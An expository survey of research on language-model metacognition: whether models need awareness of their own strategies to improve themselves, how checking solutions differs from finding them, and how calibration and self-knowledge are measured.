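# Whether a model's awareness of its own strategies is needed for self-improving problem solving, and how it is measured

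## What would it mean for a model to be aware of its own strategies?

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. It answers questions and writes programs by making these predictions one after another. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. An *agent* is a system that acts, observes the effects and adapts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to it.

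Some agents also change themselves by rewriting their own instructions, saving notes for later tasks or editing the code that runs them, and sometimes they do better on the next batch of problems. People who get better at something usually know roughly what their methods are and when they tend to work. Whether a language model needs this kind of knowledge to improve depends a good deal on what counts as a strategy and what counts as being aware of one.

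An agent that fixes bugs in a software project might have two methods. With the *test-first* method, it writes a small test that reproduces the bug, then edits the code until the test passes. With the *read-first* method, it traces the error message back through the code to the likely fault and edits there. Both count as strategies here because each is a repeatable way to approach a class of problems.

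### Three levels of strategy

A strategy can be a computation inside the network, a method written out in the model's reasoning, or an artifact stored outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives the best-known example of a strategy inside the network. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a related case in Llama 3.1 8B. To find the month six months after August, the network turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, all in a single pass. It represents each number as positions on several circles, one for the remainder after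 dividing by 2, another for the remainder after dividing by 5, and so on, and adds the remainders separately. The network uses the same mechanism for weekdays and plain sums, so it is a general method and not a memorised fact about August. When the researchers altered the mechanism's output, the model's answer changed to a different month. This is good evidence that the model uses the mechanism, although they had to amplify the signal to many times its natural strength.

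A written strategy is easier to spot. The chain of thought may contain a line such as "add the units first, then carry" or, for the bug-fixing agent, "reproduce the error before changing anything". *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) sorts sentences in model reasoning into moves like these, including breaking a problem into subproblems, checking a result by substitution, and switching approaches.

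*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares a model's written method for addition with its internal one, using versions of Olmo-3 7B from different stages of its later training. Simple classifiers could decode the carried digits from the network's internal activity about equally well in an early version and the final one. Yet when Dalton tried to flip a carry inside the network, the answer rarely changed the way a flipped carry should change it. One technique produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early version and 12.5% for the final one, and another never did in 64 attempts. The written working did become more useful with training. When the versions swapped chains of thought, those from the final version gave higher accuracy whichever version read them. The failed interventions may only mean that Dalton intervened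 in the wrong place. Still, the information a network holds internally and the usefulness of its written steps can change at different rates.

Artifacts include prompts, memories, programs and *skills*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure that records when to act, how to act, what tends to go wrong and how to judge that the job is complete. In practice, according to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a skill is usually a folder with a main instruction file, often called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference documents. The test-first method could be stored in such a folder. An agent can read the file just as a person could, so it doesn't need introspection to know what a stored strategy contains. Knowing the contents doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

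### Describing, predicting and ranking

"Awareness" of a strategy covers at least three abilities. A model may be able to describe the strategy it is using, predict whether that strategy will succeed, or rank it against another. These abilities often go together in people, but a model can have some without the others.

A model's ability to describe what it does seems to depend on the process in question. Claude correctly added 36 and 59, but when Anthropic's researchers asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such a guide. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) found that models could report fairly accurately how much weight they gave to different attributes when making certain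 choices. Training made these reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to other decisions.

Predicting how often a method will succeed and ranking methods against each other are separate abilities. Suppose that test-first fixes 60% of bugs and read-first fixes 50%. An agent that forecasts 95% for test-first and 90% for read-first is far too optimistic about both, but it ranks them correctly and will choose the better one. An agent that forecasts 54% for test-first and 56% for read-first is only six points off on each, but it will choose the worse one every time. No single measure of confidence will capture both abilities.

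A fluent description does not guarantee good judgement either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to pick out the answer that a teenager had written, then showed them their errors and collected their explanations. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that named the bias behind its mistakes most fluently was also the one most influenced by it. The models were judging other people's writing, not their own methods, so the study bears on strategies only by analogy. Still, it is a reason to test judgement directly rather than infer it from a good explanation.

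### Monitoring and control

Psychologists study this kind of awareness as *metacognition*, loosely "thinking about thinking". In 1979 the developmental psychologist John Flavell wrote of "metacognitive knowledge", which includes what people know about their own strategies. Most later work borrows its framework from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides a thinking system into an *object level* that does the task and a *meta-level* that holds a model of what the object level is doing. The meta-level receives information from the object level, which is called *monitoring*, and acts back on the task by starting, continuing or stopping something, which is called *control*.

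Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens mention a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it. A bug-fixing agent that reports "this patch will probably fail" and submits the patch anyway is an example. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, adds the reverse case, a system that applies a blanket policy without telling its right answers from its wrong ones. An agent does this if it reruns every test three times, whatever the bug. For problem solving, the value lies mostly in connecting monitoring to control. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), which applies Nelson and Narens's framework to language models, takes from it the principle that monitoring is useful only when coupled to control.

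Control that relies on monitoring can still fail if the monitoring is inaccurate. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, people could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would get it completely right on a later test. They then recalled 49% of the items, because they had overestimated how well they knew them and stopped studying too soon.

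In Nelson and Narens's model of learning, the learner chooses a strategy from a "metacognitive library" that lists how quickly each strategy should work on each kind of item. This knowledge is more specific than knowing which method is best overall. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) calls it *conditional knowledge*, or knowing when and why a strategy is appropriate.

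The bug-fixing agent shows how much a library could help. Suppose 60% of its bugs are easy to reproduce and 40% are not. Test-first fixes 80% of the reproducible bugs and 30% of the others, while read-first fixes half of each. Always using test-first then fixes 60% of all bugs, and always using read-first fixes 50%. If the agent knows which method suits each kind of bug, can tell the kinds apart, and acts on that knowledge, it fixes 68% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%). That is eight percentage points more than test-first alone, without the agent learning any new way to fix a bug.

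These definitions are functional and don't mention experience. An agent monitors its work if its judgements track how the work is going, and it controls the work if those judgements change what it does next. Nelson and Narens had already taken a similar approach to people, treating their introspective reports as readings from an imperfect instrument whose distortions can be studied. For machines, van Duijn and colleagues note that functional capacities such as metacognition can in principle be present without consciousness. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent knows which of its two methods is better while leaving open whether the agent has experiences.

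### Where awareness could enter the improvement loop

Self-improving agents mostly follow one pattern. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop in which a *proposer* writes candidate artifacts, an evaluation scores the agent with each one, and a *selector* accepts those that score higher. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) represents a round of self-improvement as three functions, which generate candidates, gather feedback and decide what to retain. Splitting the last function into selection and storage gives four steps: propose, evaluate, select and retain.

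The agent might *propose* a change to its read-first skill, such as adding an instruction to reproduce the bug before editing. An accurate description of what went wrong in earlier attempts would help it propose a sensible change. But an agent with a poor description can still propose a good change by luck, especially if it proposes many.

The next step is to *evaluate* the candidate. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the usual methods for code: static checks, tests that what already worked still works, and tasks that weren't used to develop the change. A judge can also predict which candidates will do well just before this step. *Rehearse* (2026) uses this approach for agents whose every trial is a full training run. The judge ranks the candidate changes, and only the most promising one is tried.

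To *select* is to rank versions of a skill. If the new version fixes 58 of 100 test bugs and the old one fixed 50, a line of code can choose between them, and the model doesn't have to judge either. If there are no such results, someone or something has to judge which version is better, most obviously the model itself.

The system must then *retain* the winner, so that the next round starts from it. It must also choose whether to keep other versions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of varied versions of itself, not just the current best. An agent that keeps both test-first and read-first will later need conditional knowledge to decide which to use for a given bug.

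### Three readings of "needed"

Whether awareness is *needed* for all this is ambiguous, and people who seem to disagree about it may be answering different questions.

On the strictest reading, a system cannot improve at all unless it can describe, predict or rank its own strategies. One clear counterexample would refute this. One place to look is a version of the loop in which outside tests evaluate and a fixed rule selects.

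On a more modest reading, awareness becomes necessary once no outside score exists. Bug fixes are easy to score because a test either passes or fails, but it is much harder to score whether a program will be easy to maintain in five years. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) is about whether coding agents can decide which changes to carry forward without first measuring each candidate on downstream tasks.

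A score can be too noisy to use, which blurs the distinction between having a score and lacking one. In experiments on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zeng and colleagues found that common selection rules picked the better of two candidates only about half the time, about as often as guessing would. Language models acting as judges did no better. A model's judgement could still matter when the score is noisy, but these results don't show that the judgement is reliable.

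On the weakest reading, an agent would improve without awareness of its strategies, but being able to judge its own methods helps it improve sooner, in fewer trials or further. Testing this requires running the same loop with and without that ability, with equal resources. The eight points that the bug-fixing agent gained from its library would be evidence that awareness is useful, but not that it is necessary. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), however, argue in *Position* that sustained, general self-improvement requires the agent's own metacognition. A short run of improvement on one benchmark would not refute that claim.

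Liu and colleagues find that research on language models has no agreed definition of "metacognition". Some researchers use the word for a model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Others use it for the ability to judge one's own competence from internal signals, and many use it just for rereading an answer and revising it. A much more demanding definition, of the related term "meta-reflection", requires a model to keep up its performance by visibly changing strategy when the task changes. van Duijn and colleagues therefore ask of each finding what the model monitors, how anyone knows that it does, and whether the result controls what happens next. Suppose researchers tell the bug-fixing agent to "reflect on your approach" and it then fixes more bugs. The agent may have noticed that read-first was failing and switched to test-first, but it may also just have had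 a second try, and the higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

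## How does recognising a solution differ from finding one?

A bug-fixing agent that gets a second try may write one patch that works and one that doesn't. Finding a solution means writing the working patch, while recognising it means telling which of the two works. Without tests to check the patches, the agent has to do both, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

### Where checking is easier and where it isn't

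Checking a solution usually looks easier than finding one. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search. Anyone with a reliable check also has a way to solve the problem, by proposing candidates and testing them one at a time. Solving is harder because there may be an enormous number of candidates. Whether a clever method can always avoid that search is the P versus NP question, a well-known open problem in computer science.

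Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, but a language model benefits only if it can do the checking. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Only 8.8% of the largest Qwen-2 model's answers were right, but keeping only the answers that passed its own check raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, even though checking a Sudoku answer is a simple matter of looking for repeated digits.

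Mathematical proofs are harder to check, because a long proof can be right in nearly every line and still fail. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians grade 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that leading models of the time had written for olympiad-level problems, then asked 29 models to judge the same steps. The weaker models marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5 did best, with a *balanced accuracy* of 86.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a checker's accuracy on correct items and on incorrect ones, so a checker that approves everything scores only 50%. GPT-5's score dropped to 70.6% when it had to find the first error in a solution.

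More recent models still miss flaws. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on whole proofs and found balanced accuracies between 76.6% and 87.7%. They describe two common ways a model accepts a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeats the faulty reasoning and accepts it. At other times it finds that a justification is missing, makes one up, and gives the proof credit for it, so its skill at solving interferes with its checking. One of the better prompts they found uses this habit by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial.

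A model checking a solution can quote the condition that the solution breaks and still accept it. In an example from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a girl is paid for mowing the lawn only after the first four times. The model copied that clause word for word, then accepted a solution in which she was paid for every mowing.

A model can't recognise some flaws without the right knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a single check of the whole proof caught 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. The misses came from mathematical claims that the model didn't know were false and that were presented in a rigorous-looking form. Plain facts raise the same difficulty. A model that never learned who won a village chess tournament in 1987 can't name the winner, and it can't reliably tell whether a suggested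 name is right, because it can't work out the answer by reasoning.

Open-ended work has no exact check. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that the check for a short story is an approximate judgement of quality. Choosing stories by that judgement can raise their expected quality, but it can't guarantee a good one.

Even when a program can check solutions, someone has to write that program, often before seeing any solutions. For *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones, depending on the model. One likely reason is that whoever writes such a program has to anticipate every acceptable way of doing the task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) treats anticipating solutions as a separate ability from judging an existing one. It also discusses a contrary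 earlier result, in which models were better at writing short tests for programs than at telling which tests were correct.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues turned the intuition about checking into a quantity. Call the model that answers *f* and the model that checks *g*, and let J(*f*) be the average score of *f*'s answers. If every answer is simply right or wrong, J(*f*) is the model's accuracy. The checker scores each answer, and the scores determine which answers to keep or how much weight each one gets. The *generation-verification gap* is the resulting improvement:

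gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f* after filtering or reweighting by *g*'s scores) − J(*f*)

The most important case for self-improvement is when *f* and *g* are the same model, because a model with a positive gap could in principle learn from the answers it accepts.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. When it checks its answers, it accepts 32 of the 40 right ones (80%) and 18 of the 60 wrong ones (30%). Of the 50 accepted answers, 32 are right, or 64%. The gap between this and the original 40% is 24 percentage points.

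If a model gets 95 of its 100 answers right, and a check accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the check will accept 85.5 right answers and 4 wrong ones on average. About 95.5% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of only about half a point.

The gain shrinks partly because there are only five points left to gain and partly because the check is worse. Filtering multiplies the odds of being right by the ratio of the check's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. This ratio is about 2.7 for the 40% model (80/30) and about 1.1 for the 95% model (90/80). If the 95% model had the 40% model's check, its accepted answers would be right 98.1% of the time, a gain of about three points. But its check may well be less reliable than that because, as Song and colleagues point out, the few mistakes of a very accurate model are likely to be subtle.

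They therefore also define a *relative* gap, which compares the improvement on each problem with the largest improvement possible there. For right-or-wrong answers it is the average, over problems, of:

(accuracy after filtering − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If all the problems are equally hard, the 40% model has a relative gap of 24/60, or 40%. The 95% model has a relative gap of about 11%, which would rise to 61% with the better check.

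*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* examines three large models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The most common of four answers was already right 96.9% of the time, and at least one of the four was right 99.0% of the time. A checker choosing among the four could therefore raise accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, which left too little room for improvement to make a test of checking on those models worthwhile.

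A gap of zero can have several causes. The check may accept right and wrong answers equally often. The model may give the same answer every time, which leaves nothing to choose between. Or the model may have already checked its work while solving the problem, in which case a separate check at the end adds little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and found that strong reasoning models gained very little from checking their own answers. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

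This helps to explain an apparent conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train a model, at least under some ways of checking. They tested base models, which have had no later training in step-by-step reasoning. But counting phrases is a crude measure, and Lu and colleagues also found another explanation, which is that checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution the more it resembled their own solutions. Models from a different family usually made more useful checkers.

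### What a perfect selector would achieve

A selector can only choose among the answers that a model has produced, so it helps to know how good the best possible choice would be. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measure this separately from the selector's skill. *Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt is right. *Oracle best-of-k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, which is what a perfect selector would achieve. *Oracle-gap recovery* is the share of the possible gain that an actual selector delivers:

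recovery = (selector's accuracy − pass@1) / (oracle best-of-k − pass@1)

If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being right, four attempts all fail 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so at least one is right 87% of the time. A selector that picks a right answer 60% of the time gains 20 of the possible 47 points over a single attempt, a recovery of about 43%.

The 87% figure is correct only if every problem is equally hard for the model, which is almost never true. A model could also reach 40% by always solving 40 problems out of 100 and never solving the other 60, in which case four attempts would do no better than one. If it solved half the problems 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, pass@1 would again be 40%, but oracle best-of-4 would be 67%. The correct calculation is to find the chance of at least one success for each problem, then average over problems.

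Real tasks vary widely in difficulty. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, eight attempts would include a success about 99.99% of the time. The actual figure was 79.0%, and doubling the attempts to sixteen raised it by only 0.2 percentage points. Many of the remaining tasks were probably almost impossible for this agent.

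Their selector used a model to reject weak candidates and then to compare the survivors in pairs. It recovered most of the possible gain on some tasks and much less on others:

| Task | Pass@1 | With selector | Oracle | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% | 78% |
| Harder competition maths (MATH, levels 4–5) | 48.8% | 71.2% | 75.0% | 85% |
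| Formal proofs (miniF2F-hard) | 19.5% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 43% |

The improvement on formal proofs could be chance, since it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. On software repair, 89% of the tasks that the system still failed had no working patch among the eight, so a better judge couldn't have helped with those.

Another of their experiments shows that a judge can get better at recognising solutions even when the candidate solutions stay the same. They took a fixed collection of patches written by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only what the judge could see. With access to the project's code, the judge raised the share of tasks solved from 67.0% to 69.6%, and recovery rose from 24% to 40%. Whether agents can make such choices among their own candidates is discussed later.

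Sampling more answers makes a right one more likely to turn up, but it doesn't show which one is right. Asking a judge repeatedly can help identify it, provided the judge's mistakes are independent. A judge that picks the better of two answers 60% of the time would be right about 85% of the time by majority vote over 25 independent judgements. But a model's mistakes often aren't independent. When Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over as many as 16 quick checks by gpt-oss-20B, an open model, the votes were hardly better than a single check. Letting the model reason for longer on one check worked much better.

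Uneven difficulty also complicates the idea that accepted answers are "right 64% of the time". If a model always solves the easy half of a test and never the hard half, a check that accepts every answer to an easy problem and rejects every answer to a hard one would look perfect, because all the accepted answers would be right. But the model would still fail the hard problems, since it has no right answers to them for the check to find. Song and colleagues' definition avoids this by reweighting the answers within each problem. Lu and colleagues instead pool the problems and subtract the model's accuracy from the share of all accepted answers that are right. They compared this figure with the gains models made when they kept trying until the checker accepted an answer, and it predicted those gains better with up to ten attempts than with up to three.

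### Solving and judging the same problem

Models that are better at solving are generally better at judging too. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, looked at whether this also holds problem by problem. They tested 12 models on maths, science and general knowledge questions. Each model answered the questions and also judged pairs of answers to them, choosing the better one. Their *solve-to-judge gap* is the chance that a model misjudges a problem that it can itself solve:

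solve-to-judge gap = P(judges wrongly | solves correctly)

The average gap ranged from 13.9% for the best model to 37.3% for the worst. Guessing would give 50%, so the worst model's ability to solve these problems did little to help it judge them.

In one example, the task is to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x), given that (4, 7) lies on y = 3f(2x) + 1. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly. As a judge, it then praised an answer that gave the point as (2, 2) and the sum as 4, and criticised the answer that gave 10.

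Some of the gap may arise because models solve problems inconsistently. A model that solves a problem half the time may get it right when answering but fail to work out the answer when judging. Lucky guesses also count as solutions, which may be one reason the gap was widest on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Still, knowing the answer clearly helps a model judge. When Sun and colleagues supplied the correct answer, the same Qwen model's judging accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.6%, and the best models reached about 96%.

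Training the Qwen model narrowed the gap between solving and judging only when correct verdicts were rewarded. Rewarding it only for solving the problem before it gave a verdict widened the gap from 37.3% to 44.5%. Rewarding only correct verdicts reduced it to 30.4%, and rewarding both reduced it to 21.1%. Practice at solving doesn't seem to improve judging by itself. The model also has to learn to use its solution when it judges.

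*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) gives weaker evidence than it may seem to. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were given 800 maths problems. Each model tried to solve the problems and, separately, to find the earliest error in a solution written by someone else, or report that there was none. The models were much better at assessing solutions to problems they had solved. GPT-5 correctly assessed 70.5% of the solutions to competition problems it had solved, against 24.6% for those it hadn't. Across both models and both sets of problems, the difference was between 34 and 46 percentage points.

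The study also describes mismatches between solving and judging in both directions. GPT-4 correctly computed the tangent of 315 degrees, but its assessment of another solution was scored as wrong. On a different problem, it failed to find 1/a + 1/b given a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, but correctly judged that a solution reaching the answer, 21/43, had no errors.

Neither example is very convincing. In the tangent problem, GPT-4 identified the right mistake, a confusion about which of sine and cosine is negative, and only got the step number wrong. Approving a correct solution also takes little skill if a model approves most solutions, as both models did. They recognised 73% to 97% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 5% to 10% of the flawed ones. That second range seems inconsistent with GPT-5's 70.6% on the harder proofs in *Hard2Verify*, probably partly because step numbers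 were scored strictly. GPT-5's 30.5% success rate at solving the competition problems also looks too low for that model.

The tendency to approve could also account for much of the link between solving and assessing. Easy problems are more likely to have error-free solutions, which models assess correctly by approving them. A model could therefore appear to assess best where it solves best without using its knowledge of the answer. The experiment in which Sun and colleagues supplied the answer is better evidence of a real connection, because the problems stayed the same.

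In a more hopeful comparison by Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked the steps of their own proofs. On most problems, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is a low bar, however, because a model that approved every step would get the same share right in both tasks. To do better at judging, it only has to catch more errors than the number of correct steps it wrongly rejects.

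### Recognising facts before recalling them

Factual answers come with no reasoning to check, so the difference is between recalling a name and recognising it when it appears. Song and colleagues expected no gap between the two and found almost none. On 3,610 trivia questions, the four Qwen-2 models gained less than one point from checking their own answers, even though the largest model was right only 41% of the time. Lu and colleagues also found smaller gains on knowledge questions than on maths and logic.

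In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models can recognise facts they can't recall. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, so that none could have been in the models' earlier training data. They trained models from four families, at two sizes each, on sentences that stated the facts in different words. As training went on, they tested recall by asking for the answer, and recognition by asking each model to confirm the right answer and reject a wrong one.

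Recognition came before recall in every family. At some stages it was well above chance while recall was still close to zero, so a model can recognise an answer before it can produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more gradually and stayed higher.

The researchers then replaced the answers to the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models gave the new answer when asked for it, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to check them. Nothing in the training had indicated that the old answer was no longer true.

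Commercial models show a similar pattern on real facts. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The real gap is smaller than 34 points, because guessing alone gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A model that remembered half the scores and guessed about the rest would reach 75%. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better than that, so it seems to have recognised some scores that it couldn't recall.

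The results of Davidson and colleagues suggest why the trivia questions showed so little advantage for recognition. In their account, a model is better at recognising a fact than recalling it only if it has seen the fact often enough to recognise but too rarely to recall. It can't recognise a fact it has never seen, and it can already recall one it knows well. The experiments also differ in that Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer for the model to recognise, whereas Song and colleagues had each model check only its own answers. If the right name never appears among a model's own answers, its ability to recognise that name can't improve its score.

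## How is it measured whether a model knows what it can do?

A model that recognises a right answer may still have a poor idea of how often it will produce one. A bug-fixing agent has to decide whether to take on a bug, whether to abandon an approach that is going badly, and whether to submit its patch. Each decision depends on the agent's chance of success at that moment. Researchers measure how well a model knows this chance by comparing its forecasts with what happened.

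A model can forecast its success before, during or after an attempt. A forecast made afterwards partly tests how well the model checks its work, because it can inspect what it has finished. A forecast made beforehand avoids this, but it is hard to get from a reasoning model, which may solve the whole problem in its hidden reasoning before giving a number. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, therefore switched off hidden reasoning when they asked models to predict their success on short tasks.

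Confidence also comes in several forms. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists the probabilities that the network assigns to the words of its answer, the confidence that the model states, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model's word probabilities may match its success rate while its stated confidence is far from it. Stated confidence is also coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that when models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the values were one of three round numbers.

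### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. Suppose an agent attempts four problems. It is 90% and 70% confident about the two it solves, and 80% and 60% confident about the two it fails.

The agent's average confidence was 75% and it solved 50% of the problems, so its *overconfidence* is 25 percentage points. Discrimination is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success. There are four such pairs here. The success with 90% confidence ranks above both failures, while the success with 70% ranks above the failure with 60% but below the one with 80%. Discrimination is therefore three out of four, or 0.75.

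This number is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model was more confident on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

The *Brier score* combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A lower score is better. The table compares the agent's forecasts with two alternatives for the same four problems.

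| Forecasts | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.7 on successes, 0.8 and 0.6 on failures) | 25 points | 0.75 | 0.275 |
| Each lowered by 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.213 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Lowering every forecast by the same amount removes the overconfidence without changing the forecasts' order, so the AUROC stays the same. Without this correction, the agent had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, even though the agent had some idea which problems it would solve. Anyone with a record of an agent's past results can make this correction. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because no uniform adjustment to the forecasts improves their order.

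Many studies report *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It groups forecasts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual success in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. It is 0.25 if all four of the agent's forecasts share one bin, but 0.45 with ten equal bins, where each forecast has its own.

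A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Cacioli imagines a model that states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but because every answer has the same confidence, a user can't tell which ones to doubt. A second model is right 80% of the time, and states 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is worse, at 0.16, but its AUROC is a perfect 1 because a user could pick out every error from the stated confidence.

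### Self-knowledge and the habit of saying yes

In some tests, the model only answers yes or no to a question such as "do you know the answer to this question?" A model that is usually right can do well on such a test by always saying yes. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, offers a way to separate real self-knowledge from this habit. In this theory, the original task is type 1 and judging one's own answers is type 2.

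The *type-2 d'* (pronounced "d-prime") compares how often the model says yes about questions it gets right, the hit rate, with how often it says yes about questions it gets wrong, the false alarm rate:

type-2 d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 97.7% into about 2. A model that says yes to 84% of the questions it gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong has a type-2 d' of 1. If the two rates rise to 97.7% and 84%, its type-2 d' is still 1, because only its willingness to say yes has changed.

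Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used this measure on trivia questions. They asked the model each question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in a separate one. Gemini 3 Flash got 92.7% of the questions right, and its yes-or-no judgements were correct 90.7% of the time, the best result of the three commercial models. But it would have scored 92.7% by always saying yes. The published figures imply that it said yes to about 97% of the questions it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. Its type-2 d' was 0.68, against 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the other two.

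Type-2 d' and AUROC still depend on how good the model is at the task. Someone who can easily tell two musical notes apart has clear evidence most of the time, so they have more evidence to use when they rate their confidence. To allow for this, psychologists use *meta-d'*. They first measure ordinary d' on a two-way choice, such as whether a sentence came from speech or writing. If a model labels 84% of written sentences "written" and 16% of spoken ones "written", its d' is 2. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. If meta-d' is 1.5, its ratio to d' is 0.75, which means that the model used only part of the available evidence when it rated its confidence.

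*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calculated this ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they were spoken or written, and whether the word "the" was missing, with at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had substantial self-knowledge on these simple tasks but fell short of the ideal.

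AUROC mostly tracked how easy the task was, and in one comparison it ranked two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek's AUROC on positive and negative sentences was higher than Mistral's on spoken and written ones, but Mistral had the higher ratio. A difference in AUROC between two models or two tasks may therefore reflect only a difference in skill.

Meta-d' applies to fewer tasks than AUROC because it needs a two-way choice. Cacioli explains that an open question has no such choice, and that applying the calculation anyway gives a ratio near 1 whatever the model knows about itself. An earlier version of that study made this mistake. The current version instead measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the model's confidence is known.

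The same study shows that all of these measures depend on correct marking. Its automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly when the answer was inside a longer sentence. With those marks, the less accurate each of the four models was, the more informative its confidence seemed. Correcting the marks weakened this pattern on one set of questions and eliminated it on the other.

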